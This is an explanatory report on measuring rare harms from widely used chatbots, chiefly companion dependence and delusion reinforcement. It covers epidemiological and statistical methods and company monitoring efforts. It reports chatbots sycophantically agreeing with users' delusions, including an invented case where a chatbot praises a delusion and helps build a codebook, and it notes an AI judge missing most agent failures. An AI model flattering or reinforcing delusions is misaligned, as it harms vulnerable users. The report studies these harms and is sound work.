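# Detecting rare harms from widely used chatbots early

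## What are these harms, and what does detecting them early mean?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them for work, schoolwork and practical advice, and many turn to them for company or comfort. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, each week. About half of US adults use a chatbot, and 14% use one for companionship or emotional support, according to Pew surveys cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, JCOTS.

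Clinicians and journalists have also described a minority of users who come to harm. Some lose control of how much they rely on a chatbot for companionship and give up other parts of their lives. Others develop delusions, or their existing delusions get worse, while the chatbot agrees with them. Severe cases of either appear to be rare, but a rare outcome among a billion users can still affect many people.

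Detecting harm early can mean two things. For a family, it means noticing that one person is in trouble before it becomes a crisis. For a developer or regulator, it means noticing that a product, or a new version of it, is harming people at a higher rate than before, while the number harmed is still small. A company can be good at spotting individual users in distress and still miss a slow rise in harm across all its users.

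### Companion dependence

Companion dependence means relying on a chatbot for company or emotional support in a way that the person struggles to control and that harms their relationships, wellbeing or ability to meet obligations. Heavy use alone does not qualify.

Companion dependence and harmless heavy use can look the same in a log of hours. A 34-year-old bookkeeper with companion dependence might have started talking to a chatbot in the evenings after a divorce. Eight months later, she talks to it for four hours a night. She has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it the next morning, she no longer returns her sister's calls, and her employer has warned her about lateness. A retired translator who lives alone might spend the same four hours with the same chatbot, talking about Portuguese, novels and sometimes how much he misses his wife. But he sleeps well, meets friends every Thursday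 and recently went on a two-week holiday without opening the app, so his use is harmless as far as anyone can tell.

Researchers and companies draw roughly similar lines between healthy and harmful chatbot use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life, and it cautions that heavy use may still be purposeful and controlled. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

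The number of cases depends heavily on what counts as one. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emotional reliance, which may be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive, exclusive or erodes the person's autonomy, and it assesses harm separately. The researchers read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. At least one behavior relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%, so counting the behaviors as cases would give six times as many as counting the harm. The donors were volunteers on two companion apps, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for chatbot users in general.

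Published surveys have this problem on a larger scale. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found no shared definition. Some researchers treat dependence as a synonym for addiction, some mean letting the AI do one's thinking, and several never define it. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reports rates from 17% of a sample of Chinese adolescents to 33% of a sample of Zimbabwean undergraduates, and attributes the range partly to different questionnaires and populations. Vasiliu's definition of dependence does not require loss of control, so the retired translator might well count. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists a disorder of chatbot use.

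### Delusion reinforcement

Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot confirms or elaborates a user's false and fixed belief. The DSM-5-TR defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence, and the ICD-11 adds that the person's culture does not treat the belief as normal. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) compare both definitions with cases in press and medical reports. They describe three recurring themes: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a conviction that the AI is conscious or godlike, and a romance that the user believes the AI returns. Most of these cases began with everyday use and drifted gradually. The cause they suspect most is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

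In an invented case, a 27-year-old delivery driver asks a chatbot about a physics video and then mentions an idea that traffic lights are sending him messages. The chatbot calls the idea a remarkable insight and helps him write a codebook. Three weeks later, he is sleeping three hours a night. When his brother shows him the city's published timing plan for the lights, he takes it as proof that the city is involved.

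A woman who is certain that the Moon landings were staged, and who asks a chatbot to polish her forum posts about it, has a belief that resembles a delusion but isn't one. Her belief is false and she will not give it up, but thousands of people share it and she learned it from them. Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for a rigid, preoccupying belief that others in a person's culture or subculture share. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* contrasts this with a delusion, which is idiosyncratic, and suggests that the simplest way to tell them apart is to look for other evidence of a psychotic disorder. A chatbot that helps her may be spreading misinformation, which is a different problem.

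*Health Conditions and Psychotic Experiences* estimates that around 7% of the general population has had hallucinatory or delusion-like experiences. Most of these people never develop a psychotic disorder, so a single strange message to a chatbot is weak evidence of illness.

The press often calls all of this "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that most reported cases involve delusions without the other usual symptoms of psychosis, and that the name implies a causal link nobody has yet established.

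### Why one detector will not do for both

An acute psychotic episode is hard to overlook. The driver's brother may call an ambulance, and a hospital may admit the driver, which leaves a dated record with a diagnosis. The record may not mention the chatbot if nobody asked about it, but researchers can still find the illness there later.

The bookkeeper leaves far fewer records. She has no diagnosis because none exists, and she may never mention the chatbot to a doctor. She might mention it to a therapist. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports a survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists, in which as many as 77% said that their patients use AI. But what patients say in therapy rarely ends up where a researcher could count it. Dependence also seems to take longer to develop than a typical experiment lasts. The participants Suh and colleagues followed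 had earlier taken part in a five-week trial of social and emotional chatbot use, in which attachment to the AI rose but self-reported dependence did not. Detecting dependence requires asking the same people the same questions over many months, or tracking how their use changes over that time.

Dependence and delusions also overlap. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms in themselves that may also come before a more serious breakdown. A detector built for dependence might therefore give some warning of delusions, though nobody has shown how much.

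### Prevalence, incidence and the background rate

Epidemiologists distinguish prevalence, the share of people who have a condition in a given period, from incidence, the rate at which new cases arise. If 300 of a town's 100,000 chatbot users have companion dependence in March, the prevalence is 0.3%. If 20 more people develop it in April, the incidence is 20 per 100,000 per month. Prevalence can stay high for years after a product has become safer, because old cases persist, so incidence is usually more useful for early warning.

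Both numbers depend on the case definition, which is the written criteria for counting a report as a case, and on ascertainment, which is how cases are noticed and recorded. A signal is a pattern that suggests a possible harm and justifies investigation but doesn't show its cause. Telemetry is the data a company collects from use of its product: conversations, usage times, ratings, and the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations automatically.

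The background rate is how often an outcome would occur among the same people without the chatbot. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults from before the chatbot era and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 person-years, where one person-year means one person followed for one year. At that rate, a billion chatbot users would have about 266,000 new cases a year, or roughly 5,000 a week, even if chatbots caused none of them, and some of those cases would begin the day after a chatbot conversation.

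That is only a rough guide, because most of the studies came from Europe, rates varied widely from place to place, and population registers found about two and a half times as much schizophrenia as studies that counted people arriving at a service. It also isn't comparable to OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, because that estimate is based on what users typed and does not separate new illness from old.

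An individual doctor is unlikely to notice a rare harm, even one that affects many people. Suppose a harm affects 0.01% of a chatbot's billion users, or 100,000 people. A family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of whom use the chatbot, would have an average of 0.2 cases (2,000 × 0.0001), so about four in five such doctors would have none. A doctor who did have a case would have no particular reason to think it was part of a pattern.

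### Noticing, counting, explaining, deciding

Arguments about chatbot harms are often about four different tasks: noticing that a new harm may exist, counting cases of it, showing what causes it, and deciding what to do about it.

A handful of well-described cases can be enough to notice a harm. By the time JCOTS reported, The New York Times had documented more than 50 psychological crises connected with chatbot use, which was enough to justify a closer look. Those cases couldn't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar crises went unreported. Counting how often a harm occurs requires a case definition and a denominator, the number of people among whom the cases arose.

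Showing that a chatbot caused harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A lonely person may use a chatbot more because they are lonely, and someone in the first days of a manic episode may talk to whatever will respond, including a chatbot. Even an accurate count of distressed users would not show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first.

Deciding whether to act on a possible harm is partly a matter of values and does not always require proof. JCOTS found little scientific evidence of general causal links between chatbot design and emotional harm, but still recommended legislation on the grounds that some of the harms were extreme and that companies hold information the public lacks. Someone could accept the evidence and still disagree with that recommendation. A cheap and reversible step, such as testing a new model more thoroughly before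 release, needs less evidence than a ban.

### From exposure to outcome

A harm of this kind develops in four stages. A person uses a chatbot (exposure) and exchanges messages with it (conversation). Their beliefs, mood or habits shift (change in the person), and then something happens in their life, such as a hospital admission, a lost job or a broken friendship (outcome). No single observer sees all four stages well.

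| Link | Company | Clinic | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Detailed view of its own product; no view of rival products | Only if staff ask | Rough idea of the hours |
| Conversation | Full text, where it keeps and analyzes it | Only if the patient shares it | Sometimes, often after the crisis |
| Change in the person | Indirect hints in what the user types | Good view, once the person arrives | Often the first to notice, unless the person lives alone |
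| Outcome | Rarely, unless the user returns and mentions it, or someone complains or sues | Treated cases only | Often, including cases that never reach a doctor |

The company sees the start of the chain best. Suh and colleagues note that operators can infer from their logs how much people use a chatbot and what they use it for. But the warning signs are easy to miss. OpenAI describes them as subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Transcripts are also a poor guide to someone's state of mind. According to Morrin and colleagues, two users can write much the same words in very different mental states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. They propose asking patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, linking these to health records, which would connect the two ends of the chain for at least some people.

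Benefits arise through the same chain, but they are even harder to observe, because a person who felt better and did not go to hospital leaves no hospital record. Nguyen and colleagues note in their review that some users credit companion apps with easing loneliness or suicidal thoughts. JCOTS cites studies in which loneliness, depression or anxiety fell, though the samples were small and the follow-up short. In one study of purpose-built mental health chatbots, the gains had become negligible by three months. A count of harms leaves out these benefits, so it cannot give the net effect of chatbots on their users, and a falling count does not always mean that users are better off. A company could reduce the number of worrying conversations by having its chatbot end them whenever suicide comes up, but Morrin and colleagues point to research on psychotherapy in which patients whose treatment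 ended prematurely tended to do worse.

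## How rare can a harm be and still be measured?

A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot pay people to read every conversation, so it uses a classifier to flag the ones that may come from someone in trouble. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Its positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real. Positive predictive value falls as a condition gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

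### Most alarms can be false

At a rate of 0.07%, 700 of a million users would show signs of psychosis or mania. The rate is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, used here only as an example. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag 630 of the 700. It would also flag some of the other 999,300 users by mistake, the number depending on its specificity.

| Specificity | True cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
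|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

At 99% specificity, about 16 of every 17 flagged users are not cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its estimate, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company can raise specificity by requiring stronger evidence before it flags anyone, but it will then miss more real cases.

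A low positive predictive value may be tolerable if a flag only prompts the chatbot to mention a helpline. It is a bigger problem for early warning, because false alarms hide changes in the true number of cases. Suppose real cases doubled from 700 to 1,400. At 99% specificity, flagged users would rise from 10,623 to 11,246, or about 6%, which an analyst could easily attribute to a change in what people were chatting about. At 99.99% specificity, the number of flagged users would rise by 86%.

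Pinterest's engineers face the same difficulty when they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the acceptable content makes about half of all detections false. Missed cases distort the estimate much less, since a sensitivity of 90% lowers it by only a tenth. When the estimate rises suddenly, the team therefore reruns the labeling on the same items and sends the most influential ones to human experts before accepting that the rise is real.

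### Correcting the count

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work back from the number of flagged users to the true number. The standard formula comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The flagged share is the sum of the true cases that the classifier catches, which is sensitivity × prevalence, and the non-cases that it flags by mistake, which is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Solving for prevalence gives the formula. In the example with 99.9% specificity, the classifier flags 0.163% of users, and the formula returns the correct prevalence of 0.07%.

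But a small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the company believes its specificity is 99.95% when it is really 99.9%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.126%, nearly double the true value. If it believes the specificity is 99.85%, the formula gives 0.014%, a fifth of the true value. If it believes 99.8%, the estimate is negative, which makes the mistake obvious.

Measuring specificity this precisely requires checking a very large number of users. Suppose experts confirm that 10,000 users are not cases, and the classifier flags 10 of them. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but allowing for chance, the true value could be anywhere from about 99.82% to 99.95%. Even with 100,000 confirmed non-cases and 100 false flags, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.09%.

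Medical researchers have the same problem with much more common conditions. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with an even larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

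The error rates also have to come from conversations like the ones the company is counting. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which concerns AI "judges" that grade other models' output, notes that reusing error rates across models assumes the judge makes the same errors on each. A new chatbot version may write differently and draw different messages from users, so a company should measure its classifier's errors again after each major release.

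The formula has nothing to correct when a classifier flags no cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about 20% of failures, and in one batch it flagged none. A company that reports no detected cases has told the public very little unless it also says what share of real cases its detector would have caught.

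### Having people read a sample

A company can instead use the classifier only to choose which conversations people read, and have those reviewers count the cases. A random sample of 2,000 of the million users would include only one or two cases on average, so a more efficient method is stratified sampling, in which the classifier sorts users into groups by how worrying their conversations look. Reviewers read a random sample from every group, including the users who seem fine, and analysts scale up each result by the size of its group. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for online comments. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because a human makes the final decision.

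In the example with 99.9% specificity, reviewers might check all 1,629 flagged users and confirm 630 cases. Suppose another 20,000 users scored just below the threshold, and 60 of the 70 cases the classifier missed are among them. If the reviewers checked 5,000 of these users, they would find about 15 cases, which scales up to 60. They might then check 10,000 of the remaining 978,000 users and would most likely find no cases. Their estimate would be 690 cases in total, close to the true 700.

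The prevalence estimate would be uncertain, because the last group could hold nearly 300 cases even if a sample of 10,000 contained none. A fair range for the prevalence would be about 0.066% to 0.10%. Checking the same number of users at random would find about 12 cases and give a range of roughly 0.04% to 0.13%.

Dobi and colleagues use a related method at Pinterest, choosing items with a probability that depends on a risk score and on how many people saw them, then correcting for those probabilities in the estimate. Their samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, most of them made by an AI model that humans check, they can typically detect relative week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest keeps the underlying prevalence secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method would work as well for something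 as rare as psychosis.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and scaling up from the sample multiplies those mistakes. If reviewers wrongly confirm 10 of the 10,000 users they check in the lowest-risk group, the estimate gains 978 false cases, more than the real total. Reviewers find few cases in that group, so a company can reduce this problem with little extra work by having two more people check each one. Even perfect reviewers would be judging only what users typed, and some alarming messages come from people who are joking or writing fiction.

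### Illness that would have happened anyway

An accurate count of ill users would still include people who would have become ill without the chatbot. Vaccine researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because mass vaccination reaches millions of people in a few weeks and some of them inevitably fall ill soon afterwards. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Black, Eskola and colleagues calculated that 397 of every million pregnant women vaccinated would miscarry within a day by coincidence (*Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, 2009). Wang, Wu and colleagues expected about eight coincidental cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks of vaccinating 10 million people (*The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, 2013).

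Coincidences are even harder to rule out with chatbots. A person gets a vaccine on a known date, so researchers can look for a cluster of illness in the days that follow. If someone uses a chatbot every week, any illness they develop will begin within a week after a conversation. If a person chats on three days a week, chosen at random, there is a 71% chance that an unrelated illness will begin on the day of a chat or the day after.

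If, as a round figure, 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, then about 1,900 of a chatbot's billion weekly users would die by suicide each week even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Some of these people would have talked to a chatbot in their last hours, and their families would find the transcripts. The background rate doesn't show whether a chatbot contributed to any particular death, and a transcript may contain strong evidence that it did. But the number of transcripts families find can't show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

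Chance variation in the number of cases limits how small an increase researchers can detect. A region of 1.4 million people, about the size of the Danish region whose patient records researchers have searched for chatbot-related harm, would average about 372 new cases of psychotic disorder a year at the rate Jongsma and colleagues found, 26.6 per 100,000 person-years. If the cases arise independently, the standard deviation of the yearly count is the square root of 372, or about 19, so a count between 335 and 410 would be unremarkable.

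Suppose that chatbots cause one extra case per 100,000 people a year, or 14 cases a year in the region. Nobody could detect this in a single year. Over several years, the extra cases add up faster than the random variation does, because after T years there are 14 × T extra cases, while the standard deviation is only 19.3 × √T.

A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm (counting only increases) and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Meeting it requires an excess of about 2.49 standard deviations. Setting 14 × T equal to 2.49 × 19.3 × √T gives a T of nearly twelve years. Meeting the same standard within one year would require chatbots to cause about 48 extra cases, a rise of 13%.

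This calculation is optimistic. It assumes that researchers know the background rate exactly, that the rate would otherwise stay constant, and that the records contain every case. It also applies the rate to the whole population, although Jongsma and colleagues studied only people aged 18 to 64. If 60% of the region's residents are in that age group and only they are at risk, the wait is about twenty years. The pooled rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7, so the original wait could be anywhere from ten to fourteen years.

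A larger population shortens the wait in proportion. In a country of 70 million people, the same excess would reach the threshold in about twelve weeks. But one extra case per 100,000 is a rise of less than 4%, and many other things can change the recorded rate by that much, such as a new diagnostic code or a shortage of hospital beds. More data reduces random variation but does not remove these other effects.

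*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* is a history of the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccines through the records of several health care organizations. It describes a trial run of the Datalink's methods on two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the opposite of what earlier studies had led the researchers to expect. The history attributes this result to strong long-term trends in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved.

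Background rates also differ greatly between sources. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest* compared 13 health databases in eight countries and found rates of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, ranging from 387 to 1,443 per 100,000 person-years. A researcher who compared chatbot users in one database with a background rate from another could find a large harm or benefit that didn't exist.

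### When a trial finds nothing

Experiments avoid some of these problems by assigning people to use a chatbot or not, but they are usually too small to reveal much about rare outcomes. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none develops psychosis. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For this trial, the limit is 0.3%. Among a billion users, that would be three million people, so the trial's result is compatible with a very large harm.

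The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to describe how often a drug causes an unobserved side effect can make the side effect look more common than it is. The rule also applies to subgroups. If 50 of the 1,000 participants have had psychosis before and none relapses, the upper limit on the relapse rate for people like them is about 6%, and these may be the people for whom knowing the rate matters most.

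Trials are often short as well as small. At the background rate, 1,000 people would be expected to have 0.02 new cases of psychotic disorder over four weeks. If the chatbot multiplied that risk by ten, the expected number would be only 0.2, and there would be an 81% chance of seeing no cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for them. If nobody asked the participants about strange beliefs, the rule of three can't be used for delusions, because the researchers don't know that no one had them.

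### Looking every week

A developer that wants early warning will check its data throughout the year, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If an analyst tests each week's new data separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A stricter threshold for every week would lower that chance, but it would also make a small, persistent rise harder to detect.

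Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts deal with this by carrying evidence forward from one observation to the next. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used them to track newborn babies in poor condition at a hospital in Bristol, England. Among first-time mothers the usual rate was 0.60%, and the researchers wanted to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With their formula, each baby in poor condition adds about 0.40 to a running score and each healthy baby subtracts about 0.003. The score never falls below zero, so a long good spell can't offset a later bad one. They set the chart to signal when the score reaches 1, which can happen after three bad outcomes close together.

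A higher limit gives the hospital fewer false alarms but slower detection. With a limit of 1, the chart would take an average of 710 births to detect a true rise and would give a false alarm about every 1,730 births. Raising the limit to 1.5 would increase those figures to 1,300 and 4,420. When the researchers ran the chart on the hospital's 2005 records, it signaled after 755 births and again after 1,387, and the rate for the whole year was 0.81%. A chatbot company could run a similar chart on confirmed cases after each release.

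Vaccine safety researchers often use another method, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number expected from the background rate, μ. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for the score when c is larger than μ:

score = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

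The score measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than the background risk. Researchers decide in advance how long they will watch, then choose a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period, however often they look. If they plan to stop at 20 expected cases and require at least three observed cases before any alarm, the threshold is 3.29. By the time 5 cases are expected, 11 observed cases would score 2.67 and 12 would score 3.51, so the alarm comes at the twelfth. A single test at the 5% level would need only 10, because it doesn't have to allow for repeated looks.

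How long an alarm takes depends mostly on the size of the effect. The table converts Kulldorff and Silva's averages into years of use at the background rate for psychotic disorders. These averages are for surveillance that can run to 100 expected cases, again with a minimum of three.

| Risk among users, relative to background | Average expected cases before the alarm | Years of use observed |
|---|---|---|
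| 1.5 times | 28.5 | 107,000 |
| 2 times | 8.9 | 33,000 |
| 3 times | 2.8 | 11,000 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 5,700 |
| 10 times | 0.34 | 1,300 |

A chatbot with a billion users accumulates about 114,000 person-years of use every hour, so it reaches 107,000 in just under an hour. But a company's logs don't contain the diagnoses that are also needed to measure a harm.

Health insurers' records contain diagnoses, and South Korea's cover the whole population. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) went back through the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people and ran MaxSPRT month by month, using only the data available at the time. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, normally affects two or three in every 100,000 people aged 18 to 39 each year. In that age group, the test signaled at the end of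 September 2021, after only 11 cases following a first dose of an mRNA vaccine and 7 following a second. The Korean authorities recognized the link in March 2022.

The test might have been slower if other countries hadn't already reported myocarditis after vaccination. Jeong and colleagues suspect that these reports had made Korean doctors more likely to diagnose it. News coverage of AI psychosis could have the same effect on psychiatrists, who may now ask about chatbots when they didn't before.

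Later data confirm some early alarms but not others. A Vaccine Safety Datalink team running weekly tests found a rise in seizures after 43,353 doses of a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine, and the seizures clustered seven to ten days after the injection. According to slides from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a later analysis confirmed the result. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, describes a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome early in the rollout of the shingles vaccine Shingrix that did not persist as more data came in. Gandhi and colleagues found no studies that used this kind of rapid monitoring for anything other than vaccines. They suggest that it suits brief exposures followed quickly by an acute illness. Chatbot use fits that description poorly.

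Monitoring many outcomes brings the false alarms back. *Active surveillance for adverse events* reports that the Datalink followed five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the researchers should expect one or two even if every vaccine were safe. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that MaxSPRT also assumes old data stay fixed. A company that relabeled last year's conversations with a better classifier would break that assumption.

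MaxSPRT also doesn't correct for a misleading background rate, which can be the larger problem. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 93 outcomes that the 2009 flu vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. With nine monthly looks and historical background rates, 28.0% of these outcomes set off a false alarm. MaxSPRT reduced that to 18.3%. The researchers then used the same outcomes to estimate how far off their comparisons tended to be. Adjusting for this error as well reduced false alarms to 5.4%, but in simulations it often caused the test to miss more real effects.

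Something similar could work for chatbots. If heavy users appear to have more psychosis than other people, but also more broken wrists and appendicitis, the comparison group is probably wrong.

### What makes a rare harm easier to find

A low background rate helps detection most. In the region of 1.4 million people, 14 extra cases a year take nearly twelve years to detect against a background of 372 cases a year, but would take only months if the background were 5.

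A distinctive outcome has much the same effect, because researchers can then ignore most other illness. Delusions that a chatbot is a god or a lover are distinctive, since almost nobody had them before chatbots existed. But delusions often involve whatever technology is common at the time. Some of today's patients might have had delusions about television in an earlier decade, so delusions about chatbots could become more common without any rise in psychosis.

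A harm that falls mainly on one group is also easier to detect. Suppose all 14 extra cases occurred among 14,000 residents whose background risk was ten times the average. Without the harm, that group would have about 37 cases a year, and researchers could detect the excess in around fourteen months. An early hint of such a group comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, which found that chatbot use that worsened psychosis was most common among patients in their first episode. But researchers need to choose the group before they look at the results, because anyone who searches enough groups will find one with an excess by chance.

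Finally, a harm is easier to measure if exposure changes suddenly. Chatbot use has grown over several years, along with many other changes that might affect mental health. But a new model can reach every user on a known date, or reach half of them a month before the rest. A jump in cases after each group's release date is much harder to attribute to other causes than a slow rise.

Companion dependence has few of these advantages because it develops slowly, has no diagnosis, and resembles loneliness and other compulsive habits that were common before chatbots. The best opportunity to measure it may come when a company suddenly changes or withdraws a companion that people are attached to. Researchers could then compare how the same users were doing before and after, but only if they had begun surveying those users before the change.

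## What can a company see in its own conversation data?

A company knows exactly when it changed or withdrew a chatbot, and it has conversations from before and after. Hospitals and outside researchers usually have neither the date nor the conversations. But a chatbot's logs include conversations about taxes, computer code and heartbreak, so a company has to do a lot of sorting before it can count possible harms, and each step can add errors.

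Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a detailed account of how it does this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for what it calls disempowerment, meaning conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Delusion reinforcement is one example, so much of the method would also suit a narrower search for it.

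### From conversations to a count

The first step is to write a taxonomy that defines each kind of problem and gives examples of its severity. Sharma and colleagues rated distortion of beliefs about reality, value judgments and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. They used the same scale for four factors they expected to make distortion more likely: attachment, reliance, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. To settle the boundaries between levels, they had Claude quiz a researcher on invented examples.

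Next, a small, cheap model discards conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as routine programming. In the Anthropic study, this model kept 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%. When the team tested it on 5,000 other conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the detailed classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale. It also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which could exclude some very serious cases, such as a user who plans to attack an imagined persecutor.

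A larger model then rated the remaining conversations on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe distortion, it also checked for signs that the distortion had taken effect, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers call this "actualized" distortion to distinguish it from the potential for distortion.

People then check some of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations and compared those ratings with the model's. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews.

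The last step is to total the results and find what the flagged conversations have in common. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio, which lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A language model writes a short description of each flagged conversation. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and uses the numbers to group the descriptions. A model then summarizes each group, using illustrative phrases but no direct quotes.

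These summaries can reveal mistakes that a count alone would not. The authority scale was meant to identify users who treat the AI as their superior, but one of the largest groups consisted of users who wanted the AI to call them "Master". The researchers could see from the summary that the classifier had wrongly included these users.

Privacy protection also makes some checks harder. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that summaries did not always match the conversations behind them, and a researcher who can't open those conversations can't easily tell which summaries are wrong. Privacy rules also prevented the team from following a user from one conversation to the next.

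### What OpenAI has reported

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common three kinds of warning signs were among ChatGPT users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these estimates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
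| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

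None of these figures is a count of the harms this report covers. OpenAI's taxonomy includes isolated delusions as a less severe sign, but it's unclear from the company's post whether the 0.07% includes them. If it doesn't, the estimate leaves out many people like the delivery driver, who had a delusion but no other symptoms of psychosis. Heightened attachment also differs from companion dependence. A classifier may detect that a user prefers ChatGPT to people, but it can't confirm that the user has stopped seeing other people.

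The post also gives no sensitivity or specificity for the classifiers, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for errors. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's responses were desirable, not whether users were ill. That agreement is also modest, since two clinicians who each approved half of the responses at random would agree 50% of the time.

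OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with these. If it reported 0.10% next year, the increase could mean that more users were ill, the classifier was more sensitive, or the taxonomy was broader. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and publishing both results.

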